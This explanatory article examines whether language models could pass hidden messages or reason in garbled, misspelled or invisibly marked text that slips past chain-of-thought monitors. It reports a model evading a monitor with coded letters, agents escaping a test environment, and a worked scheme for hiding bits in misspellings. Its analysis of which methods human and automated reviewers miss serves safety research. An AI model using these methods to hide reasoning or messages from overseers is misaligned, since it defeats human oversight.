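# Obfuscated text as a channel for hidden messages and encoded reasoning between language models

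## Hidden messages, encoded reasoning and garbled text: what the terms mean

Obfuscated text is text made harder to read by misspelling, scrambling, odd splitting or spacing, or unusual characters. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often still recover its meaning. This matters for AI safety because developers check on their models partly by reading what the models write. If two models could pass information through text that looks damaged or untidy, or if one model could reason in such text, developers might miss it. Whether models can do this depends on several abilities that are easily confused. The terms that distinguish these abilities come partly from cryptography and partly from much newer research on how models reason.

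### Tokens, written reasoning and monitors

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens are chunks of characters, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model then uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long answer.

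A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out, in ordinary tokens, before it answers or acts. Researchers first got models to do this by telling them to think out loud, which improved their results on hard problems. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer, mostly through reinforcement learning that rewards a good final result and doesn't constrain how the reasoning is worded.

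*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is part of how a model does long calculations, not just a commentary for readers. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return from a high layer to a low one only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model must therefore write intermediate results and read them back, using the chain of thought as working memory, much like the carried digits in long multiplication.

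That argument shows that the text must hold *some* of the information, but not that a person can understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the tendency of models, which learn from human writing, to use words roughly as people do. They grant that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings, and that most monitoring would then fail.

Models also need to write out less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests had reached problems that would take about six minutes. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, expects models to become harder to monitor through their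 written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, partly for this reason.

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads a model's text to catch unwanted behaviour. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, mainly because it improves their performance, and letting another model read it is a second use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning text of another.

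Reading a model's chain of thought is useful because models are often surprisingly frank in it. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which a model wrote "Let's hack" in its reasoning before exploiting a flaw in its task. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the chain-of-thought monitor the company now uses was not running at the time and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI was judging its own tool after the event.

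This kind of monitoring has a known gap even when nobody hides anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that it works best against harms that need complex reasoning and misses harms that need little. The worry about obfuscated text concerns the cases where monitoring should work, because the model has to write its reasoning down and the monitor reads it.

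### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, set out the standard picture of hidden communication in a 1984 paper. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters, which the warden's agents carry. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to pass off a forgery as genuine, but only if he can read everything in them. The prisoners therefore need a way to hide their plans in letters that he reads.

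Steganography hides the fact that a message exists, whereas encryption hides only its content. Encryption won't help the prisoners because the warden can see that a letter is unreadable, which is enough for him to act. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells a version in which he throws both prisoners into solitary confinement. The paper also mentions a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic and found that criminals were reacting to the presence of encrypted signals nearby.

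So the prisoners need a cover text, an innocent-looking letter with the real message hidden inside it. Anderson and Petitcolas follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the warden knows the method but lacks a secret key that the prisoners somehow share. Under their working test, a scheme is secure only if the warden, without the key, cannot tell a letter that contains a hidden message from one that does not, so a scheme that only stops the warden from reading the message fails.

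Simmons's own solution left the wording of the letters alone. Each letter carried open text and some authentication bits (yes-or-no choices) that let the receiver recognise a forgery. Simmons later summarised the arithmetic in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a letter has *r* authentication bits, the prisoners can use *l* of them as a secret channel, where *l* is smaller than *r*. This leaves *r* − *l* bits to protect against forgery and takes none from the open text. With 20 authentication bits, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use ten of those bits for their escape plan, the forger succeeds about once in a thousand.

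Hiding a message in text requires some feature of the text that can vary without anyone minding, such as spelling, spacing or the choice between two words that mean the same thing. A pattern code is a message carried by *which* errors, spaces or word choices occur, regardless of what the words mean. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story from the 1980s in which Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaks from her cabinet, had word processors programmed to encode each minister's identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked document could be traced to its source. The capacity of such a channel is the number of bits it delivers to the receiver, per answer or per kilobyte of text.

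The warden can also alter messages. Wartime censors sometimes reworded telegrams in case the exact phrasing carried a hidden meaning. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the choice of word mattered. With language models, a paraphraser can play the censor's role. It is a trusted model that rewrites another model's text to preserve its meaning and remove anything hidden in its form.

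### Writing to another model and writing to oneself

A language model can hide a message in text for a different model to read, as one prisoner does for another in Simmons's example. A model can also write for itself, recording an intermediate result that it cannot otherwise carry forward and reading it back a few hundred tokens later. Encoded reasoning, in the broad sense, is this second case, in which a model writes intermediate steps in a form that it can use but its monitor cannot understand. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, describe it as a model passing information to its future self.

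Encoded reasoning is more demanding than sending a hidden message, because the model doesn't start with the content it has to hide. It must work out each step and disguise it in the same text, without a separate scratchpad. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) splits this task into two skills, computing a hidden intermediate result and embedding it in a coherent text about something else. Evidence that a model can do the embedding is therefore weak evidence that it can do both. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, 2026) reaches the same view from training experiments.

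When does written reasoning count as steganographic? Skaf and colleagues set two conditions:

1. The monitor cannot detect the reasoning.
2. The reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses particular tokens in the text to solve the task.

The second condition rules out several things that look suspicious but carry no message. A model under pressure to keep its reasoning clean might write nothing before its answer. Or it might do the reasoning internally while it writes, using the extra computation that each new token brings, so that the choice of words makes no difference. For example, a row of dots used as filler tokens gives a model more computing steps before it answers, but the dots contain nothing to decode. One way to tell the cases apart is to alter the written reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes, which would show that it depended on the words.

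The first condition is less definite because it depends on who is reading. Skaf and colleagues note that reasoning one monitor misses may be obvious to a stronger one. They use "obfuscated" to mean that the reasoning goes undetected, not that the text looks damaged. Their monitor was a program that searched for forbidden strings, and one of their models got past it by writing single letters in place of "Heads" and "Tails". A person reading the same text would have found that odd and could probably have worked out what the letters meant.

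Karpov does not call this steganography, because his definition requires that the act of hiding also be hidden. He distinguishes four kinds of evasive reasoning that other papers sometimes group together, and places the work of Skaf and colleagues under the second.

| Kind of reasoning | What the monitor sees | Where the real reasoning is |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic | Ordinary text about something else | In the form of the text; the model needs those exact tokens |
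| Ciphered | Readable symbols with shifted meanings, such as letters standing for the two sides of a coin | In the text, and open to anyone who questions the model or works out the code |
| Coded hints ("dog-whistling") | Plain prose with a slant, such as repeated doubts about one applicant | In the tone; there is no hidden message to extract |
| After-the-fact excuses ("gaslighting") | Plausible reasons for a choice, such as why a software test can be skipped | Somewhere other than the text, which holds no hidden information |

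This dispute is partly about words, but Karpov's distinction has practical consequences. A better reader is a good remedy for ciphered reasoning, because the text is visibly strange. It may not be enough against true steganography, where the text looks normal, so the natural defence there is to rewrite the text. Schulz makes a similar distinction with different labels, reserving "encoded reasoning" for text that is openly illegible. The broad sense covers both openly illegible text and text that looks normal.

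### One sentence in three forms

Misspelled text can play two quite different parts in all this. Here is a harmless sentence, first plain, then as a garbled message, then as cover for a pattern code:

> The train to Leeds leaves at noon from platform four.
>
> Teh trian ot Leesd laeves ta nooon form paltfrom fuor.
>
> The trian to Leeds leaves at noon from platfrom four.

A garbled message contains the sender's own words in damaged form, and the reader has to repair them. The second line gives the time of a train. The exact damage doesn't matter, because many other garblings would have led the reader to the same sentence.

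In the third line, the text about the train is only a cover for a hidden message. Suppose the two parties have agreed that a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. The ten words then give 0100000010, which is binary for 258, and that number might be a room number or an entry in a list they share. Ten words can carry at most ten bits this way. If someone corrects the spelling, the hidden number is lost, though the text about the train still makes sense.

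The warden sees at once that something is wrong with the second line, although he can probably read it, so it works like a weak cipher. The third line just looks hastily written to him, but if he knows the rule and there is no secret key on top of it, he can read the 258 as easily as the receiver can. A warden who is himself a capable language model can presumably repair garbled text about as well as the prisoners can, so garbling a message helps them only against a weaker reader, such as a person skimming or a program that searches for particular words.

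Language models are known to be good at repairing text like the second line. That skill might help them with pattern codes like the third, since a model that repairs "trian" has to register, somewhere in its computation, that "trian" is not "train". But repair consists largely of discarding the errors, much as people who read quickly miss typing errors, while a reader of a pattern code has to keep track of the errors and ignore what the sentence says. Writing a pattern code also takes more than garbling text, because each error must fall in its proper place and nowhere else, in prose that still sounds natural.

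## How language models read misspelled, scrambled and oddly split text

Language models receive garbled text uncorrected. The tokenizer splits each garbled word into tokens from its fixed vocabulary, and the model has to work out the word from those tokens. A garbled message can therefore convey only what the receiving model can recover.

### How a typing error changes the tokens

Most models use byte-pair encoding, a type of tokenizer. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), developers build its list of tokens by splitting a large body of text into single bytes (roughly, letters) and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Frequent words end up as single tokens. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so the same string always gives the same tokens. No merge crosses from one word to the next.

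The word "relationship" is common enough to be one token in Meta's Llama models. If a typist swaps two of its letters, the tokenizer can no longer merge them all into that token, so it splits the word into shorter ones.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| relationship | relationship |
| relatoinship | rel + ato + ins + hip |
| relation ship | relation + ship |

The cuts in the middle row are only an example, because each family of models has its own list. In every family, though, the fragments have different numbers from the whole word, and those numbers don't show that "hip" was once the end of "relationship". An inserted space causes a different problem. "Relation" and "ship" are both ordinary words, so neither looks misspelled, and the model has to recognise that "ship" doesn't mean a boat here.

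Damaged text also takes up more tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic problem in which mistyped keys lengthened the question from 48 tokens to 63. The model answered 4, a number it had copied from the question, instead of the correct 14.

### How the layers put a word back together

A model repairs scrambled words as their tokens pass through its layers. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this repair in three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 7,556 passages, each containing a word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They kept the word's first and last letters in place and scrambled from a quarter to all of the letters between them, so that "relationship" became, for example, "relatinioshp".

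At every layer, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of the word's last fragment with its representation of the undamaged word. Each representation is a long list of numbers, and they measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The score was near 0 at the lowest layer and rose layer by layer. It came close to 1 by the last layer when only a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were scrambled. In the largest model, the score for badly scrambled words fell again in the upper layers. The researchers suggest that the model had begun to treat those strings as unrelated to the original word.

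A model combines the fragments through attention, the mechanism by which it draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Attention is divided among many units called heads, and certain heads concentrated on the pieces of the scrambled word. In the smallest model, two heads in the lowest layer did so only when the word was damaged. When Zhu and colleagues reduced a model's attention to unusual tokens, its accuracy fell, by up to 31 percentage points on mathematics problems. The model therefore needs the information in the odd fragments, even though they also disrupt its processing.

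Context made little difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores, the repair worked almost as well as before, with a slight drop only when no context remained. The choice of long words probably explains much of this. Few words of ten letters or more share all their letters with another word, so the letters alone are usually enough to identify the word. Context should matter more when the letters fit more than one word.

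### When two words scramble into the same string

"Typoglycemia" is a joking name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are scrambled. It comes from an internet text that wrongly credits the finding to Cambridge University. Words like "form" and "from" become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, so Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked why such scrambling doesn't destroy more information.

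Researchers put the letters of every word in a fixed order and looked for words that gave the same result. In the classic version, the first and last letters stay in place and the inner ones are alphabetized, so "there" and "three" both become "tehre". In the extreme version, all the letters are alphabetized, so "listen" and "silent" also give the same result. They applied both versions to the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English with 1,094,782 distinct words by their count. In the classic version, 1,372 words (about 0.12% of the vocabulary) shared a result with at least one other word, compared with 13,904 (about 1.27%) in the extreme version.

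Many of the colliding words are very common, so these percentages understate the problem. In the classic version, each colliding word occurs 1,828 times on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. In the extreme version, the average is 2,567 and the total is about 36 million, more than a third of the corpus. A reader who ignores letter order altogether must therefore rely on context constantly.

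Context was nearly always enough to identify the original word. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each colliding word and scored the candidates with BERT, an older and much smaller Google model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. The original word scored highest in 96.6% of classic cases and 97.0% of extreme ones. Part of this success may come from pairs in which one word is much more common than the other. For example, a program could do well on "with" and "whit" by always guessing "with". BERT also received the rest of each sentence in clean form, whereas the reader of a fully garbled message has to repair the context and the word together.

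Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch, on clean, classic and extreme versions of Wikipedia. On a standard set of language tasks, the models averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively. With four times as much training, the classic model rose to 0.709 while the extreme one stayed at 0.694. This fits the idea that classic scrambling mostly disguises information and extreme scrambling loses some of it. But each word was always rearranged the same way, so the models could learn the result like a new vocabulary item. A chatbot reading "relatinioshp" for the first time has a harder task, so the study is better evidence of how much information survives in scrambled English than of how current models recover it.

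### Restoring a scrambled sentence and using it

Large models could read completely scrambled words by 2023. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) took recent news sentences, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and scrambled all the letters of every word, including the first and last. One scrambled sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna". They asked the models to restore the original sentence and, in a separate task, to answer a question from the scrambled one.

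For restoration, they counted the single-letter changes needed to turn one text into the other, a measure called edit distance. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, reduced the distance to the original by 95%. For question answering, they corrected for what a model might get right without reading the passage:

(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) ÷ (accuracy with clean text − accuracy with random letters)

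GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this measure, so it kept most of the benefit of having the passage, but less than its nearly perfect restorations would suggest. The two results can differ because a restored sentence with one wrong letter still counts as nearly perfect, but if that letter is in the name that answers the question, the answer may be wrong.

Other models of the time did reasonably well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when all the letters were scrambled. On algebra problems with every word scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Cao and colleagues left all the numerals intact, though, and later results show that this helps considerably.

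### Correct spelling in unfamiliar tokens

Scrambling text changes both the letters and the tokens. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues left the text untouched and changed only how the tokenizer split it. The word "cat", for example, can reach the model as one token, as "c" and "at", or as three single letters. They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, either splitting words at random into smaller valid tokens or splitting all the text into single characters.

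Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when text was split at random points and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models that did better on ordinary text also coped better with these splits. Smaller pieces sometimes helped, as when Llama did better at counting letters after receiving them one by one.

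Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a model can recognise an oddly cut word and whether it can identify its spelling as correct. Llama 3.1 8B repeated such words correctly 92% of the time. But when they showed it an oddly cut, correctly spelled word beside a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, it was right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters for pattern codes because the reader has to identify exactly which words contain errors.

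Training in conversation also affects how a model replies to such text. Models trained only to continue text recognised the words about as well as models trained to answer instructions, but their replies imitated the errors they seemed to perceive, with spellings such as "haviin" and "hoome". The instruction-trained models replied in normal English.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages and found that English stayed comparatively stable, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian lost more performance. Random cuts lowered average performance by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, relative to each model's normal score. Splitting the text into single characters lowered it by 41%, 16% and 21%. Larger models lost slightly less. On mathematics problems,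 random cuts lowered performance by 21% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and by 16% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

### Typing errors and misplaced spaces in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some versions gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, or inserted one to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Others ran words together or split them, with a 30% chance for each word. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

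| Damage | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 |
| Typing errors | 74.4 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 34.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.2 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 34.1 |
| Words run together | 76.7 | 70.2 | 81.4 | 41.0 |
| Words split | 76.7 | 70.4 | 81.0 | 37.2 |

Missing and misplaced single spaces had little effect on the larger models. Long runs of spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than typing errors did, but barely affected Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 was tested with minimal reasoning, so its figures probably understate what it can do. An AI judge checked 2,400 damaged questions and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. Its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human experts on a smaller sample.

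Zhu and colleagues varied the severity more systematically, putting typos in 5% to 30% of the words. Each typo either replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems and on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Words damaged | Maths, wrong key | Maths, swapped letters | Yes/no, wrong key | Yes/no, swapped letters |
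|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 56.9 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| 20% | 46.1 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 19.1 | 16.3 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

At 30%, the yes-or-no scores were not far above guessing. Adding "um" and "you know" made the questions longer but did almost no harm at any level.

The newest model in any of these tests is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a generation behind GPT-6 Astra. With reasoning switched off, its average score over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when 10% of words contained wrong-key typos, and to 85.8% when 10% had swapped letters. With reasoning switched on, its score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. But they used only 100 questions per benchmark for this model, and Romanou and colleagues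 found a small effect in the other direction, with Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged text shrinking from 2.8 points to 2.4 when it reasoned in writing.

These losses are hard to reconcile with GPT-4's ability to read sentences in which every word was scrambled. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to words being split into unfamiliar tokens, but full scrambling splits words at least as badly. Their own tests also show that the number of tokens isn't decisive. When they imitated the errors of software that reads scanned pages, which confuses similar-looking characters, words split into even more tokens, yet the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. They think these tokens were familiar from training. Which words are damaged probably explains part of the remaining difference.

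### Numbers, names and short messages

Numbers are the clearest weak point. If someone types "51" for "15", the result is still a valid number, and no dictionary or neighbouring word shows that it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in 10% of the words in mathematics problems that four models had solved in clean form. The models then failed 77% of the time when a swap fell on a numeral and 33% of the time when the swaps missed the numerals. A careful person would also get many of these problems wrong, because the original number is no longer in the text. These failures still limit garbled messages, because senders often want to convey a time, a price or a room number.

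Errors in numbers can't explain all the lost accuracy. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical tasks when 10% of the words contained a mistyped character, and few of those answers depend on a number. The drop is too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions, and has no good explanation yet.

There is less evidence on rare words and names, which are harder to test. Wang and colleagues chose only words common enough to have their own token, which excludes most surnames and technical terms. GPT-4 did restore "oJn amRh" to "Jon Rahm", but he is a well-known golfer and the sentence was about a golf tournament. An unknown person's name in a sentence with no helpful context would presumably be much harder, because several orders of the letters might look plausible. BERT's mistakes in the study by Sperduti and Moreo also suggest that rare words are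 harder. It chose correctly between "form" and "from" 99.7% of the time, but between "spectre" and "sceptre" only 39% of the time. For "premiss", a rare spelling that shares its letters with "impress", it was right 31% of the time.

A short message makes this worse because it gives the reader less context. One sentence in the same study was "could you give me your number there?", and BERT ranked "three" above "there". Both are possible English, and only the rest of the conversation could show which was meant.

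Small models usually handle corrupted text less well than large ones, but size and general ability are poor predictors of how well a particular model copes. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports testing 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, scored close to normal on a hard knowledge test when the text had a 50% error rate. This may be partly because small models score so low on hard tests that their scores have little room to fall.

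### When repair makes the answer worse

Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B correct damaged text before answering. On mathematics problems with wrong-key typos, this recovered half of the lost accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model's corrections changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. An automatic tool that replaced suspicious words with the closest known word restored 67% to 70% of them correctly, but it did not reliably improve accuracy for any of four models on either task. Replacing a damaged word with the wrong real word also removes the sign that there was an error.

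A model can also understand damaged text but fail a task because it copies the damage into its answer. Romanou and colleagues gave models programming tasks with split words in the instructions. The models often worked out what the program should do but copied the stray spaces into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so it would not run. A test that only checks whether the code runs would count this as a failure to read, though a person looking at the code could see that the model had understood the task.

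## What human readers can decode and what they overlook

People can also read damaged text, often without noticing the damage. A person checking a model's text may read it easily and overlook its errors, or may see at once that something is wrong but be unable to read it. The text may also contain characters that the screen doesn't show.

### How much jumbled letters slow people down

Scrambled words slow readers down even when the words seem easy to read. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students at the University of Durham as they read 80 sentences. The scrambled versions swapped two neighbouring letters in every longer content word (a noun, verb or other word that carries meaning), or about 40% of the words.

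| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Eye pauses per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half said they hadn't understood a few words. The researchers think the true effect on reading is larger, because they left most of the words unchanged.

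Replacing letters slows reading much more than reordering them. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, reading time doubled for words like "pncblem", whose new letters resemble the old ones, and tripled for words like "prkylem". It quadrupled when the wrong letters came at the start of the word. Reordering keeps all the right letters, and these results suggest that readers need them and can't rely on context alone.

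### Why the first and last letters are not enough

The internet text behind the name "typoglycemia" says that readers need only the first and last letters of a word to be in place. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, tested this by scrambling three sentences from BBC News according to that rule. The first, about a "plocie cehckipont", is fairly easy to read. The third turns "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr" and "cancer patient" into "ceacnr pintaet", and most people will get stuck on it.

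Davis and his colleagues suggest several reasons why the original text is so readable. Words of two or three letters can't change under the rule, so "the", "and" and "you" stay intact and preserve the grammar. In one sentence of the text, 8 of the 15 words are spelled normally. The longer words mostly have neighbouring letters swapped, as in "porbelm", which is easier to read than "pborlem". They also keep roughly the right sound, never form another real word, and come in a predictable order. Without these features, readers may be unable to recover the original from text scrambled by the same rule. One of Davis's correspondents, Clive Tooth, composed the sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that sherpas had pitons and plates or that seraphs had pintos and petals.

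Dennis Norris, also of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, attributes the tolerance for swapped letters to speed. Readers gather just enough evidence to identify a word and then move on. Someone who is sure of the letters in "raed" but not yet of their order can settle on "read", because "raed" isn't a word. This would also explain why people overlook such errors, since they move on before working out the order of the letters.

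How often readers overlook swapped letters is less certain. The best-known figure is an anecdote about one reader, from a letter Graham Rawlinson wrote 23 years after his 1976 doctoral thesis on scrambled words. He recalled that this fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page of muddled text. The eye-tracking results show that letter swaps disturb reading, but a reader can slow down by a tenth without knowing why.

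### Missing and misplaced spaces

Removing the spaces between words disrupts reading far more than swapping inner letters. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) gave French speakers seven-word sentences, with or without spaces, and with or without swapped letters in three words. The swaps never touched the first two or last two letters of a word. Thirty-two people read silently while a camera tracked their eyes, and another 20 read aloud.

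| Text | Silent reading time per sentence | Target words read aloud correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.88 seconds | 98.8% |
| Letters swapped | 2.11 seconds | 94.3% |
| No spaces | 3.20 seconds | 85.3% |
| No spaces, letters swapped | 3.50 seconds | 69.8% |

Silent reading took 71% longer without spaces. The two kinds of damage also made each other worse, probably because without spaces a reader has to recognise each word to find where it ends. Some of the errors in reading aloud were words that people never reached, because each sentence stayed on the screen for only four seconds.

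Nobody could overlook a sentence without any spaces, and the readers rated it as much harder to read than normal text. A few misplaced spaces matter more for hidden messages, but there is much less research on them. The nearest evidence is a Danish study of how many errors people notice.

### How many errors readers miss

Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, gave 211 Danish high school students two texts with 100 errors in about 1,500 words. The students had to skim as fast as they could and underline every error they noticed, without going back. They caught 54% of all errors and 71% of word-order errors, but only 33% of misspellings. The misspellings included compound words split by a stray space, such as "by vandring" for "byvandring" (city walk), which the students caught 32% of the time. Both halves of "by vandring" are real words, so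 a space in the middle of a syllable would probably be easier to spot.

Careful proofreaders do better but still miss many errors. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults seven minutes to proofread each passage of about 350 words, several times as long as reading alone takes. They failed to detect 39% of the errors. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammatical errors and 39% of the errors in meaning, such as "moon" for "sun".

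So spelling errors were the easiest to catch in one study and the hardest in the other. The different tasks must account for some of this, since the Danish students were skimming. The kind of misspelling probably matters as well. Shafto's errors included swaps such as "graeter" and "suonds", whereas most of the Danish ones sounded like the correct word. Søby and colleagues cite earlier research in which slips such as "toujousr" for the French word "toujours" attracted more attention than misspellings that sound right. The word's outline matters too. *The science of word recognition* (Larson, 2005) describes an experiment in which readers missed 13% of misspellings that kept the outline, such as "tesf" for "test", and 7% of those that changed it, such as "tesc".

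At these rates, a reader will almost certainly notice that a text containing a pattern code has misspellings, but will rarely find all of them, which is necessary to read the code. Suppose a text contains ten misspellings and the chances of noticing each one are independent. A reader who notices one in three, as the Danish students did, will miss all ten only about 2% of the time. Even at the 76% rate of Shafto's proofreaders, a reader will find all ten only about 6% of the time. The message therefore stays hidden only if the reader dismisses the mistakes they notice as ordinary errors. Readers may well do that with a hurried email, but they are less likely to with the output of a chatbot, which normally spells well. A suspicious reviewer can also run a spelling checker, which finds most of the errors at once.

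A person reading a model's log probably notices even fewer misspellings than the people in either experiment, because nobody has asked them to look for misspellings and they are reading to find out what the model did.

### Text that people can see is odd but cannot read

People stop understanding text when it is scrambled enough. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019), 20 young and 20 older adults read sentences in which about four words out of eleven had neighbouring letters swapped. They answered 94% of the questions about the sentences correctly, and did no worse on sentences with swapped letters than on normal ones. Afterwards they went through a list and circled any word they didn't understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled none of the words with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two. The list also contained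 ten random strings of letters, and on average they circled nine of those. One of these strings, "eoynam", is an anagram of "yeoman". The researchers had told everyone in advance that some letters might be out of order, so the test measured whether readers understood the words, not whether they noticed the swaps.

Nobody seems to have given people and current language models the same scrambled or encoded text and published both scores. Cao and colleagues present their scrambling tests as a way to reveal differences between models and human readers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models and people recover scrambled words in fundamentally different ways. But Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on measurements inside Llama models, which don't show who reads better. The only way to judge that is to compare separate experiments, which used different texts and questions.

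Whether people or models read scrambled text better seems to depend on how badly it is scrambled. People may well do better when the damage is light. Warrington's readers coped with letter swaps in more than a third of the words, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions when 30% of the words had such errors. However, the people had an easier task, since they read one simple sentence at a time. When all the letters of every word are out of order, models almost certainly do better. GPT-4 restored such sentences nearly perfectly in 2023, whereas a person has to solve an anagram for each word.

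But a reviewer can use software to solve the anagrams. When Davis wrote his page on the subject, he mentioned a program that was already much better than people at unscrambling text. Software can also decode standard encodings such as Base64, which writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Nobody can read Base64 at sight, but anyone who recognises it can decode it in seconds with a free tool. Heavily garbled text is therefore a poor way to hide a message, because it draws a reviewer's attention and delays them only briefly.

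The logs of AI agents are full of strings that reviewers are used to skipping, such as file checksums, session keys and compressed data, so a garbled message that resembled one of these might still escape attention. A private code that no standard tool can decode would also keep its content secret, but it would look strange in the middle of ordinary prose.

### Characters that the screen does not show

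Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, gives each character its own number, and a font supplies the shape that appears on the screen. Some characters have no shape or width. The zero-width space, for example, marks a point where a long string may break across two lines. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring characters link up, which matters in Persian spelling and in many emoji.

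Look-alike letters are visible, but they have the same shape as other letters. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "o" used in Russian are separate characters with different Unicode numbers, but most fonts draw them identically. The table shows three versions of the word "noon" and their sizes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text.

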